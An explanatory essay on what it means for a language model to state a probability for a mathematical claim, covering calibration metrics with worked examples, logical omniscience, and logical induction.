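# Degrees of belief about mathematics and logic in language models

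## What would it mean for a language model to be 70% sure of a theorem?

People use language models to answer mathematical questions, write proofs and work on unsolved conjectures. Researchers often ask a model how likely its answer, or some conjecture, is to be true, and many report the model's number as its degree of belief. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Such numbers are awkward to apply to mathematics because a theorem's truth does not vary from one occasion to another.

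In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to state its confidence in each answer twice, once before working on the problem and once after. One problem was to count the ways ten chords can pair off twenty points on a circle if no two chords cross or share an endpoint. The model's initial confidence was 0.30. It then wrote out its working, recognised the count as a Catalan number (a sequence that counts many kinds of non-crossing arrangement), divided 184,756 by 11, and correctly answered 16,796 with a confidence of 0.70.

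It is hard to say what the 0.70 describes, because the number of pairings is fixed at 16,796. The 0.30 is even stranger, because the model gave it before there was an answer it could refer to.

### How the number gets onto the page

A language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and estimates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the steps. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises these lists based on the surrounding tokens. The last layer computes a score for each possible next token, and the scores are then normalised into probabilities that sum to 1. To produce text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input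 and runs the function again.

Training sets the parameters of that function. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over vast amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually followed more probable. Freiberger (2025), in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, describes two common steps that developers take next. In one, people write ideal answers to a large set of prompts, and the model learns to produce similar outputs. In the other, people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer, usually get further training on problems whose answers a program can check.

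The string "0.70" is therefore text like the rest of the output. The program sampled its tokens from a distribution, so another run on the same problem might print 0.60. Other numbers could also be read as confidence, such as the probability the model computes for the token "yes" after a true-or-false question, or the share of repeated runs that end in 16,796. These numbers can differ from each other and from the printed one.

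### Credence, coherence and calibration

Keeling and Street define credences as mental states that correspond to degrees of confidence in propositions. In people, credences and preferences together explain behaviour. For example, someone who has a high credence in rain and dislikes getting wet takes an umbrella. Reporting that a model has a credence of 0.7 in a theorem attributes such a mental state to the model, and that attribution may be false even where the number is useful.

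A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability. For sentences A and B there are three:

- No credence is negative: P(A) ≥ 0.
- A logical truth has credence 1: P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ stands for any sentence that logic alone makes true.
- If A and B cannot both be true, the credence that at least one of them is true equals the sum of their credences: P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B).

Other rules follow. A sentence and its negation cannot both be true, and "A or not A" is a logical truth, so P(A) + P(¬A) = 1. If A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Logically equivalent sentences must have the same credence.

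*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) shows what the rule about equivalent sentences implies for mathematics. Once the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1, every theorem that follows from them is equivalent to ⊤ and must also have probability 1. By this standard, the only acceptable credence in "there are 16,796 pairings" is 1, and 0.70 is a mistake. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience, and no reasoner with finite time can meet it. In Yuan's example, a sensible person gives each of the ten possible values for the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰ a probability of about 1/10, although nothing random produced the digit. Similarly, if one knows only the size of a number N, the probability that it is prime is about 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰.

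The mathematician George Pólya described patterns by which a conjecture becomes more or less plausible. Later researchers asked how an agent with limited computation should be uncertain about logical facts, and in 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed logical induction, a standard that an actual algorithm can satisfy. Language models have since made the question empirical as well, because they output probabilities for mathematical claims when asked.

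A forecaster is calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the claims it gives probability p are true. On this reading, a language model's "70% sure" means that 70% of the mathematical claims to which it assigns 0.70 are true. This applies only to a collection of claims, so a single 0.70 is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, whether the claim turns out to be true or false. A forecaster can also be miscalibrated even if its probabilities for each claim and its negation add up to 1, for example by giving 0.9 to every false claim and 0.1 to its negation.

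### Four things the percentage can be about

Calibration compares a probability with an outcome, so we have to specify the outcome. For a mathematical claim there are at least four candidates, and an invented example shows how they differ. Let G be the conjecture that every whole number has a certain property, which a program can test for one number at a time. Computers have tested the first trillion numbers and found no exception. A user asks a model whether G is true, and the model answers "no". A well-informed onlooker might then hold the following probabilities, taking Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) as the axioms.

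| Target | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is G true? | 0.95 |
| Provability | Does a proof of G from the Peano axioms exist? | 0.85 |
| Own answer | Is the model's answer, "no", right? | 0.05 |
| Settlement | Will the model prove or refute G today, with the tools it has? | 0.02 |

If the axioms prove only truths, G cannot be more likely to be provable than to be true. The gap of 0.10 is the onlooker's probability that G is true but has no proof from these axioms, a possibility that Gödel's incompleteness theorem leaves open. If G is false, some number lacks the property, and a finite calculation would show this. The onlooker therefore gives 0.85 to a proof and 0.05 to a refutation, so anyone's chance of settling G from the Peano axioms is at most 0.90, however long they work.

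The probability of not-G also depends on what the 0.70 for G is about. If it is about truth, not-G must get 0.30. If it is about provability, not-G gets at most 0.30 and perhaps much less, since both sentences may lack a proof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts a market that pays out when someone proves a sentence, whose prices would track provability, with logical induction, in which the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1 even if neither is provable. If the 0.70 is about whether G gets settled, not-G also gets 0.70, because whoever settles one settles the other. Confidence in one's own answer also stays at 0.70, provided the model gives opposite yes-or-no answers to G and not-G. A model that prints 0.70 for both a claim and its negation therefore violates the probability axioms if the numbers are about truth, but not if they are about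 settlement.

In the chord problem, the training procedure determines what each of the two numbers estimates. Finlay and colleagues had the model attempt each training problem 32 times. They rewarded the first number more the closer it came to the share of those attempts that succeeded, and they rewarded the second according to whether the particular answer was right. So the 0.30 estimated the probability that the model would solve the problem, and the 0.70 estimated the probability that 16,796 was correct. For a question with a single numerical answer, the second estimate can also serve as a credence in the mathematical claim that the number of pairings is 16,796.

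The probability that a proof is correct can be lower than the probability that its conclusion is true, because a flawed proof can have a true conclusion. A recent example involves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Before anyone had finished checking it, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the likelihood that it was correct at 98 to 99 percent, as *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reported. Since a correct proof entails the hypothesis, a coherent credence in the hypothesis could be higher than his figure for the proof but not lower.

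A language model can give a high probability of settling a conjecture that it has good reason to think is false. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed a hundred conjectures in geometric analysis and estimated the probability that it would prove or disprove each one. One conjecture was that a certain weighted surface area of a convex body is below 2 in every dimension. The model gave a probability of 0.99, having already found a counterexample while compiling the list. A nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 4.8 is enough to disprove the conjecture, since its weighted area is about 2.01. A reader who took the 0.99 as the model's confidence that the conjecture was true would have concluded the opposite of what the model had found.

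Whether a conjecture gets settled also depends on things outside the mathematics. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran language models on 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, and they resolved 147 at $50 per attempt. The best model resolved 44 of a random 100 of the 492 at $200 per attempt. A forecast that a model will settle a conjecture has a definite outcome only if it specifies the model, the tools, the budget and the judge.

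A carefully worded prompt can specify what the model's probability refers to. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for the probability that a new step in a derivation is true, given the steps before it. But the prompt also tells the model to give 1.00 to any step that makes no mathematical claim, such as "Let me think", so some of the resulting numbers are not probabilities that a claim is true.

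### Scoring a set of forecasts

Suppose a model gives probabilities for six claims, and two of the claims, A and C, turn out to be true. The outcome y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

| Claim | Forecast p | Outcome y | (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
| C | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| D | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6400 |
| E | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| F | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4900 |

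The Brier score is the mean of the last column, (1/N) Σ (p − y)², which here is 2.5275 / 6 = 0.421. A perfect forecaster scores 0. These forecasts are worse than writing 0.5 every time, which scores 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bands and compares the average forecast in each band with the share of claims in it that are true. It then averages the gaps, weighting each band by the number of forecasts it holds:

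ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average forecast in band b − share true in band b|

With bands a tenth wide, E and F average 0.725 and neither is true, a gap of 0.725. C and D average 0.825 and one is true, a gap of 0.325. A and B average 0.925 and one is true, a gap of 0.425. Each band holds two forecasts, so the ECE is the plain average of the gaps, 1.475 / 3 = 0.492. The result depends on the choice of bands, particularly in small samples. If each forecast had its own band, the ECE would be 0.558.

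AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the forecasts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting one half. Two true and four false claims make eight pairs. Claim A ranks above all four false claims, and C ranks above three of them and below B, so the AUROC is 7/8 = 0.875. Random forecasts would give 0.5 on average.

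So the order is good and the probabilities are bad. Two other forecasters, scored on the same six claims, help to separate these qualities.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecasts above | 0.421 | 0.492 | 0.875 |
| The same forecasts, each lowered by 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.158 | 0.875 |
| One third for every claim | 0.222 | 0 | 0.5 |

Lowering every forecast by the same amount removes most of the calibration error without changing the forecasts' order. A forecaster who gives every claim a probability of one third has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) when a third of the claims are true, but cannot tell true claims from false ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out this weakness of ECE.

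Real models show both patterns. One of the training methods that Finlay and colleagues compared on mathematics problems gave an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508, which suggests that the model printed nearly the same number each time. Khaitan and colleagues found the reverse. On the 87 conjectures that survived their audit, the model's average forecast of success was 0.617, but it settled nine, about 10%. The Brier score was 0.351 and the ECE 0.513, yet the AUROC was 0.714. Someone could have used those forecasts, at least as a rough ordering, to decide which conjecture to try next, but not to estimate how many the model would settle.

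### Why mathematics is a special test

An election forecaster's doubt is partly about facts that nobody has yet. The chord problem, by contrast, contained everything needed to answer it. Between the 0.30 and the 0.70, the model received no outside data and had only its own working to go on. More calculation can always settle doubt about a provable or refutable claim without any new observation, although the calculation may be far too long for anyone to carry out.

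Mathematical proofs can also be checked unusually strictly, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and two groups from the Lean community confirmed it the day after its release. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools established that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs then validated the proof.

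Comparing the statements matters because a proof checker certifies only the statement it receives. Khaitan and colleagues tested a conjecture about a differential equation with a parameter a. Their version allowed a = 0, where the equation holds automatically and so imposes no condition. The model found a counterexample there, and Lean accepted it. They counted this as a failure because the counterexample was correct for the statement as written but did not settle the intended conjecture. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes similar cases in which models were given conjectures from recent papers. One proposed counterexample was the trivial group, which has a single element and which the conjecture was probably never meant to include. A probability of 0.70 can be well judged for a conjecture as written but badly off for the conjecture as intended, so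 anyone who scores it has to decide beforehand which of the two counts.

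## Why does probability theory leave no room for doubt about theorems?

The demand for certainty about theorems rests on two rules of coherence: a logical truth, which holds in every possible case, has credence 1, and a claim is never more probable than what it entails. The second rule follows from the addition axiom. If A entails B, then B is true in two kinds of case: those in which A is true, and those in which B is true without A. These exclude each other, so

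P(B) = P(A) + P(B ∧ ¬A) ≥ P(A).

A theorem of arithmetic is usually not a truth of logic. It follows from axioms, and each proof uses only finitely many of them. Let A be the conjunction of the axioms used in some proof of a theorem T. Since A entails T, P(T) ≥ P(A), so an agent who is certain of the axioms must be certain of T. Doubt about the axioms allows little doubt about T, since an agent who gives A a credence of 0.99 must give T at least 0.99, however long the proof is and whether or not anyone has found it.

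In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) lists cases in which requiring certainty about theorems seems wrong. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, it was hardly irrational to be less sure of the theorem than of the axioms of arithmetic, and the first proof Wiles presented contained an error. The axiom of choice, the well-ordering theorem and Zorn's lemma are equivalent given the other usual axioms of set theory. Probability theory therefore requires someone certain of those other axioms to give all three the same credence, even if nobody has yet proved the equivalence.

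Dogramaci points out that requiring a rational person to accept whatever follows from her beliefs by one simple step, such as inferring B from "A" and "if A then B", is as demanding as requiring her to accept everything that follows from them. Logicians have proof systems in which a chain of simple steps reaches every consequence in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some"). A person who never misses a simple step therefore ends up believing every such consequence of her beliefs.

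Coherence allows doubt about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Yuan describes a theorem about assignments that give all the axioms of a theory probability 1. Such an assignment is coherent exactly when it comes from a probability distribution over the theory's models, which are the structures in which the axioms hold. The probability of a sentence is then the chance that it is true in a model drawn at random from that distribution. Theorems are true in every model, so they get probability 1. A credence of 0.95 in the invented conjecture G is therefore coherent only if the axioms leave G undecided, and the onlooker who held that credence did not know whether they do.

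### The far digit of π

Someone who hasn't computed the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰ could assign a credence of 1/10 to each of the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9". These credences pass every check possible without computing the digit. They sum to 1, each negation gets 9/10, and "the digit is even" gets 5/10. But a long enough calculation from the axioms would prove one of the ten sentences and refute the other nine. Coherence therefore requires a credence of 1 in the provable sentence and 0 in the rest, although the requirement doesn't show which sentence is provable.

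In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967), Hacking considers a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. That person could comply with probability theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Even if she did compute it, the theory cannot describe what she learned. In the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns E replaces her credence in each sentence X with her earlier credence in X given E. If E is a theorem, its probability was 1 from the start, so conditioning on it changes nothing.

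### Two arguments for obeying the axioms

*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) sets out the two main arguments philosophers give for the axioms of probability, one about bets and one about accuracy.

The betting argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It assumes that a person with credence p in a claim should be willing to pay any amount below p × $10 for a ticket that pays $10 if the claim is true. Someone who is 70% sure of rain, for example, should be willing to pay $6.49 for a $10 ticket on rain. Under the argument, credences are irrational if they lead someone to buy tickets that together lose money in every possible case. A person who gives a theorem T a credence of 0.7 and its negation 0.3 will pay $2.90 for a ticket that pays $10 if T is false. T is true in every logically possible case, so she is certain to lose her $2.90. If she had bought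 the same ticket against rain, she would have gained $7.10 on a dry day.

James Joyce's 1998 argument is based on accuracy instead of money. It uses a measure of how far a credence is from the truth, such as the squared error that the Brier score averages.

| Credence | Error about rain, if wet | Error about rain, if dry | Error about a theorem, in every logically possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
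| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under Joyce's argument, credences are irrational if some alternative is more accurate in every possible case. This rules out a credence of 0.7 in a theorem. The theorem is true in every logically possible case, so a credence of 0.7 always has a squared error of 0.09, while a credence of 1 always has an error of 0. The argument doesn't rule out a credence of 0.7 in rain, because any higher credence is less accurate if it stays dry and any lower one is less accurate if it rains.

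Both arguments depend on which cases count as possible. Pettigrew uses results by de Finetti and by Predd and colleagues to show that, for any list of cases, the credences that avoid a sure loss are also the ones that no alternative beats for accuracy in every case. These credences are the weighted averages of the truth values in the listed cases, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If T is true in all of them, every weighted average is 1. If T is false in even one, a credence of 0.7 in T is the weighted average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, and neither argument rules it out.

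The digit of π works the same way. There are ten cases, one for each possible value, and a credence of 1/10 in each sentence is the equally weighted average of its truth values across them. The total squared error of these credences is 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90, whichever digit is right. Someone who picks a digit blindly and is certain of it has an error of 0 if right and 2 if wrong, which averages 1.8 over the ten cases.

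### Is it irrational to risk a loss that nobody can compute?

Pettigrew argues that the list should include more than the logically possible cases. If it held only the actual world, anyone who chose an option that turned out worse than another would be irrational, which confuses the best choice with the rational one. Limiting the list to the logically possible cases repeats the mistake on a smaller scale, because a person may not have reasoned long enough to discover which cases those are. Dogramaci objects to the accuracy argument on similar grounds. A person who has seen no proof of Fermat's last theorem would be more accurate if she were certain of it, but not more rational.

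The π example makes the sure-loss argument look even weaker. A person with a credence of 1/10 in each digit is certain to lose if she buys only tickets on wrong digits. But a bookmaker would have to know which digits are wrong to exploit her, and nobody does. If he sells her all ten tickets at $0.99 each, she pays $9.90 and collects $10.

Defenders of omniscience reply that failing to see a logical consequence is still a worse fault than lacking a fact. In an example by David Christensen, which Dogramaci discusses, Cherry and Kelly both believe that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but only Kelly believes that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger. Kelly has reasoned badly, but Cherry has done nothing wrong. Christensen argues that removing all such failures would result in logical omniscience, at least as the ideal that human reasoning falls short of.

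Dogramaci answers that "ideal" has two meanings. It can describe a theory that ignores limits on time and memory, as a physicist ignores friction. This simplification is convenient but gives no reason to accept absurd results. "Ideal" can also describe a person who obeys every norm of rationality perfectly. Such a person might still be slow, since "calculate faster" is not a norm of rationality. Kelly is at fault because the conclusion matters to her and is one step away, whereas most theorems don't interest most people and aren't close to anything they know. Lack of interest no longer excuses a person or a model that has been asked about a theorem, but being far from a proof still does.

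Pettigrew requires omniscience only of agents with unlimited computation and storage. He draws on I. J. Good's theorem that information never lowers the expected value of a decision if getting it uses no resources. An agent that can calculate without using resources therefore has no reason to stay ignorant. Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, considers agents without this advantage and models how much computation their inferences take. A sure loss shows that better credences exist, but whether a person is at fault for not having them depends on how much work it would have taken to find them.

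### Making room for doubt

Hacking replies by changing the list of cases. In the version Pettigrew develops, a case is personally possible for someone until her experience or reasoning has ruled it out. A student who has just learned truth tables may be unsure of Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, when she starts to check it. She completes the four rows one at a time, and she hasn't ruled out every case in which the formula is false until she completes the last one. From then on, she must be certain of the formula.

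Another of Pettigrew's examples shows how much this permits. It uses three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". For someone who has not noticed how C is built, there are eight cases, one for each way of marking the three sentences true or false. Any credences are then acceptable, even 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. Once she sees that C is "A or B", she can rule out four of the cases. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as her credence in A and in B, and no higher than their sum. If she also learns that A and B exclude each other, her credence in C must equal the sum.

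Such a rule may forbid nothing. Dogramaci raises this objection to a related proposal by Robbie Williams, whose list contains the cases that a person thinks might be actual. A student might follow a correct proof and be certain of its premises but still doubt the conclusion. She can answer that, for her, the conclusion might be false, and the rule then permits her doubt. Any apparent violation could be excused by adding a case to the list. Pettigrew replies that ruling out a case and setting a credence are separate processes, so a person can rule out a case and still set the wrong credence. A logic teacher who has proved a formula many times might, through some lapse, still give it credence 0.5. This reply works only if there is some way to tell what a person has ruled out without looking at her credences. Dogramaci's own version ties the requirement to knowledge. Someone who has considered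 a claim and is in a position to know it should give it credence 1. Nobody is in a position to know a remote consequence without a proof, so this version doesn't require certainty about it until then.

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) starts from a problem in empirical science. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for over half a century. This evidence, e, already had credence 1, so it could not have raised anyone's credence in the theory, h. Einstein discovered that h entails e, but a logically omniscient agent would have known this as soon as the theory was proposed. Assuming logical omniscience therefore causes problems for the account of empirical science as well as mathematics.

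Garber's remedy is to treat "h entails e" as one more sentence, with no internal structure that the probability axioms can see. He compares the result to a pocket calculator, into which the user enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. Coherence then requires certainty about combinations such as "h or not h", but it allows any credence in the entailment sentence. Garber adds one condition so that the sentence behaves like an entailment:

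P(A ∧ B ∧ "A entails B") = P(A ∧ "A entails B").

This rules out giving any credence to a case in which A is true and entails B while B is false. Garber proves that one can still give nearly every such entailment sentence a credence strictly between 0 and 1. In his numerical example e has credence 1, and the rest looks like this:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
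| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agent's credence in h starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the agent then learns that h entails e, that credence rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The same calculation works in mathematics. In a discussion below Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who is 50% sure of a formula she has worked out for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend tells her that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this test, and she had assigned a probability of 0.1 to her formula being wrong but passing anyway. Her credence rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. But algebra alone determines that the formula passes, so under the classical axioms she should already have been certain that it would, and her friend should have taught her nothing.

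On Garber's scheme, someone who is certain of the axioms can therefore give "the axioms entail T" a credence of 0.7. His extra condition then requires a credence of at least 0.7 in T itself. But the scheme still requires certainty about truth-functional tautologies. Peirce's law is one of these, so the student with the truth table cannot coherently doubt it unless she treats the whole formula as a single unanalysed sentence. Some tautologies are also hard to check. A truth table for 300 letters has 2³⁰⁰ rows, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. How much doubt coherence allows also depends on how finely the user divides up the sentences she enters.

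Robert Stalnaker instead holds that a belief state is a set of possible worlds. A person believes a claim if it is true in all the worlds in her set. A theorem is true in every possible world, so on this view everyone already believes it. Stalnaker explains the apparent ignorance as ignorance about language. A person who doubts "there are 16,796 pairings" does not know whether the sentence expresses the one necessary truth or a falsehood. What the sentence expresses could have been different, because its words could have meant something else. But she may know what every word means and how the words combine. Those facts determine whether the sentence is true, and working out the answer from them is again a mathematical problem.

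Stalnaker adds that a person's beliefs may be split into several states that guide her in different situations. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo illustrate this with a crossword solver who cannot find an English word ending in "MT", yet answers correctly when asked whether "dreamt" is one. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reports two objections. Soysal objects that a mathematician working on a proof seems to hold the axioms and the rules of inference in a single state, and on this theory each state still contains all its own consequences. Bjerring and Tang object that if a person sees in one situation that A entails B and that B entails C, the theory implies that in this situation she also has the information that A entails C, but people often miss such connections.

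The last reply adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. Pettigrew mentions a world in which the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only finitely many primes. A person who has not yet ruled this world out can give it some weight, and her credence in a theorem is the total weight of the worlds where the theorem holds. Deciding which impossible worlds to admit is hard. If they must respect every simple step of inference, the steps combine to make every theorem true in every world, so every theorem again gets probability 1, but if they need not respect any, a world is little more than a list of sentences marked true or false. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, found something similar in Max Cresswell's treatment of knowledge. Once amended to avoid its worst results, Cresswell's treatment becomes a theory about sentences, which defenders of possible worlds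 usually want to avoid.

### Can anyone have a credence of 0.70 in a theorem?

The probability axioms require a credence of 1 in every theorem, so anyone with a credence of 0.70 ought to raise it. On the view that beliefs are sets of possible worlds, nobody can have a credence below 1 in a theorem. The claim that ten non-crossing chords can pair twenty points in 16,796 ways is then the same claim as Fermat's last theorem, because both are true in all possible worlds. Nobody could give 0.70 to one and 0.95 to the other, and an observer who attributes 0.70 to a person or a model describes an impossible state. Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean such attributions literally. If so, the view makes every attribution of uncertainty about a theorem false, regardless of what happens inside the model.

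This is a good reason to look for other objects of credence, since mathematicians do have doubts about theorems. *Probability and Propositions* contrasts sets of worlds with structured propositions, which are built from the individuals and properties that a belief is about. Structured propositions separate the chord result from Fermat's last theorem, but they still have trouble with calculation. If each numerical expression contributes only the number it stands for, "184,756 divided by 11 is 16,796" expresses the same proposition as "16,796 is 16,796", and the small model would have learned nothing from the division it carried out in the chord problem. Sentences separate all of these. David Chalmers argues against using natural-language sentences as the objects of credence because a creature without language can have thoughts, but this objection is weaker when the believer is a language model.

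*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes interpreting AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, including subjective probability. Whether these attitudes could include doubt about a theorem depends on what a proposition is.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* whether coherence norms apply to language models. They argue that a model trained only to predict text may, like a toaster, have no beliefs and so be neither rational nor irrational. Its internal states are correct if they help it predict the text, whether or not the text is true. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for these states, which can then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues measure the strength of a belief by the model's next-token probabilities. These probabilities depend on the sentence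 in the prompt, so they can differ from one theorem to another.

If rational degrees of belief must obey the classical probability axioms, a model is irrational whenever it gives a theorem a probability of 0.70. By that standard, a mathematician who gave Fermat's last theorem 0.70 in 1990, before it was proved, was also irrational, and every finite reasoner fails somewhere. The standard therefore doesn't distinguish a model that gives a theorem 0.7 and its negation 0.3 from one that gives 0.7 to both, even though the second model could have avoided its mistake without proving anything. Such mistakes are a real concern, because *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) found incoherent probabilities even on claims outside mathematics.

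### Which reply fits a system that reads sentences?

Hacking, Garber and Stalnaker were writing about people and scientific reasoning, so applying their replies to language models extends their views. Stalnaker's point about language is a poor explanation of uncertainty about the digit of π. A model learns from text and could well be unsure which strings are true, but it can define π, explain decimal places and describe an algorithm for the digits, and still be unable to tell what the digit is. A number that measured doubt about language would also not be a credence in the theorem.

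One of Stalnaker's own examples suggests a better explanation. He describes a machine with two components, each of which tests whether one of two input numbers is odd or even. Together the results determine whether the sum is odd or even, but no output of the machine depends on this until someone adds a third component to combine them. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that the machine lacks a processing step and need not have divided beliefs. A language model is similar, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers before producing each token and has to write out any longer calculation. This explains why a model that has the axioms in its prompt can be unsure of a theorem, but not how unsure it should be.

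A combination of Hacking's and Garber's approaches, with sentences as the objects of credence, fits that best. A prompt can contain "A entails B" as a sentence separate from A and B, as Garber's calculator requires. Pettigrew's answer to Dogramaci needs evidence of what a reasoner has ruled out, apart from the probability it states, and a reasoning model's written working provides some. This evidence is imperfect because a derivation can contain a mistake, so a model that has derived a theorem may reasonably give it a probability below 1.

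However, the same claim can be written as different sentences, such as "N is even" and "N is divisible by 2." A model could give these sentences different probabilities without breaking any rule until it has connected the two. An observer can say that the model is 70% sure of a theorem, rather than of one wording of it, only if the probability stays the same across wordings that the model treats as equivalent.

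Hacking's condition is also very permissive before the reasoner has done any work. A reasoner who has ruled out none of the ten values for the far digit of π may give each a probability of 1/10, or may give 0.91 to the digit 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. Nearly everyone would call the second assignment unreasonable, but excluding it takes a further requirement. Logical induction, for example, requires that no efficient bettor can gain without limit, which eventually brings the probabilities for such digits close to 1/10.

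## What standard can a reasoner with limited computation meet?

A usable standard has to allow doubt about unproved theorems but rule out arbitrary credences, such as 0.91 that a particular distant digit of π is 7. Full coherence doesn't allow doubt about any theorem, proved or not, and no machine can achieve it, however fast it runs.

### No program can be fully coherent

Suppose a program C takes any sentence of arithmetic and prints a probability for it as an exact fraction. Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences yields a sentence χ that is true exactly when C prints a number below 1/2 for χ, and Peano arithmetic proves this equivalence. If C prints a number below 1/2 for χ, then χ can be proved from the record of the run, so a coherent C would print 1. If C prints 1/2 or more, χ can be disproved from the record, so a coherent C would print 0. C is incoherent in both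 cases. The argument works for any consistent theory that can describe computations, and it doesn't depend on the program's speed or memory.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) treats a coherent set of credences as the state a reasoner would reach after thinking forever. A program can approach this state without reaching it. Given a sentence φ and a number n, the program prints a probability Mₙ(φ), and it may run longer as n grows. Abram Demski described such a program in 2012. As n grows, its probability for each sentence converges, and the limits are coherent.

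The subscript n indicates the computation budget behind each credence. A reasoner with an ordinary budget should assign a probability of about 1/10 to each possible value of the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰. With an astronomically larger budget, the same reasoner should assign probability 1 to the correct value and 0 to the others, even though it has received no new outside evidence. A report of being "70% sure of a theorem" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the computation budget.

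Convergence alone is too weak a standard for a reasoner. Consider a program that assigns 0 to every sentence until it finds a proof of that sentence, and 1 from then on. It eventually gets every theorem right, but its numbers are useless before it finds a proof, which is when people would want them. A better standard has to constrain the probabilities a reasoner gives before it finds a proof.

### A market in sentences

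*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the betting argument for the probability axioms to get a standard that a reasoner with limited computation can meet. In the original argument, a sure loss counts against a person even if no bookmaker could find the bets that cause it, whereas in logical induction a loss counts only if an efficient program could bring it about.

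Time is divided into days. By day n, a proof process has listed a finite set of proved sentences, and no sentence is ever removed from the list. The list might contain, for example, every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at the posted prices. A price of $0.75 on day n represents a credence of 0.75 that day.

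A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n stays below some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, so the market would have no price at which the trader stops. If the trader's orders vary continuously, there is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

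A trader's cash and shares on day n have a total value under each way of marking sentences true or false that fits the sentences proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if, across all days, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then. From that day on, each new share costs 50 cents and is worth $1, so the trader's gains grow without limit.

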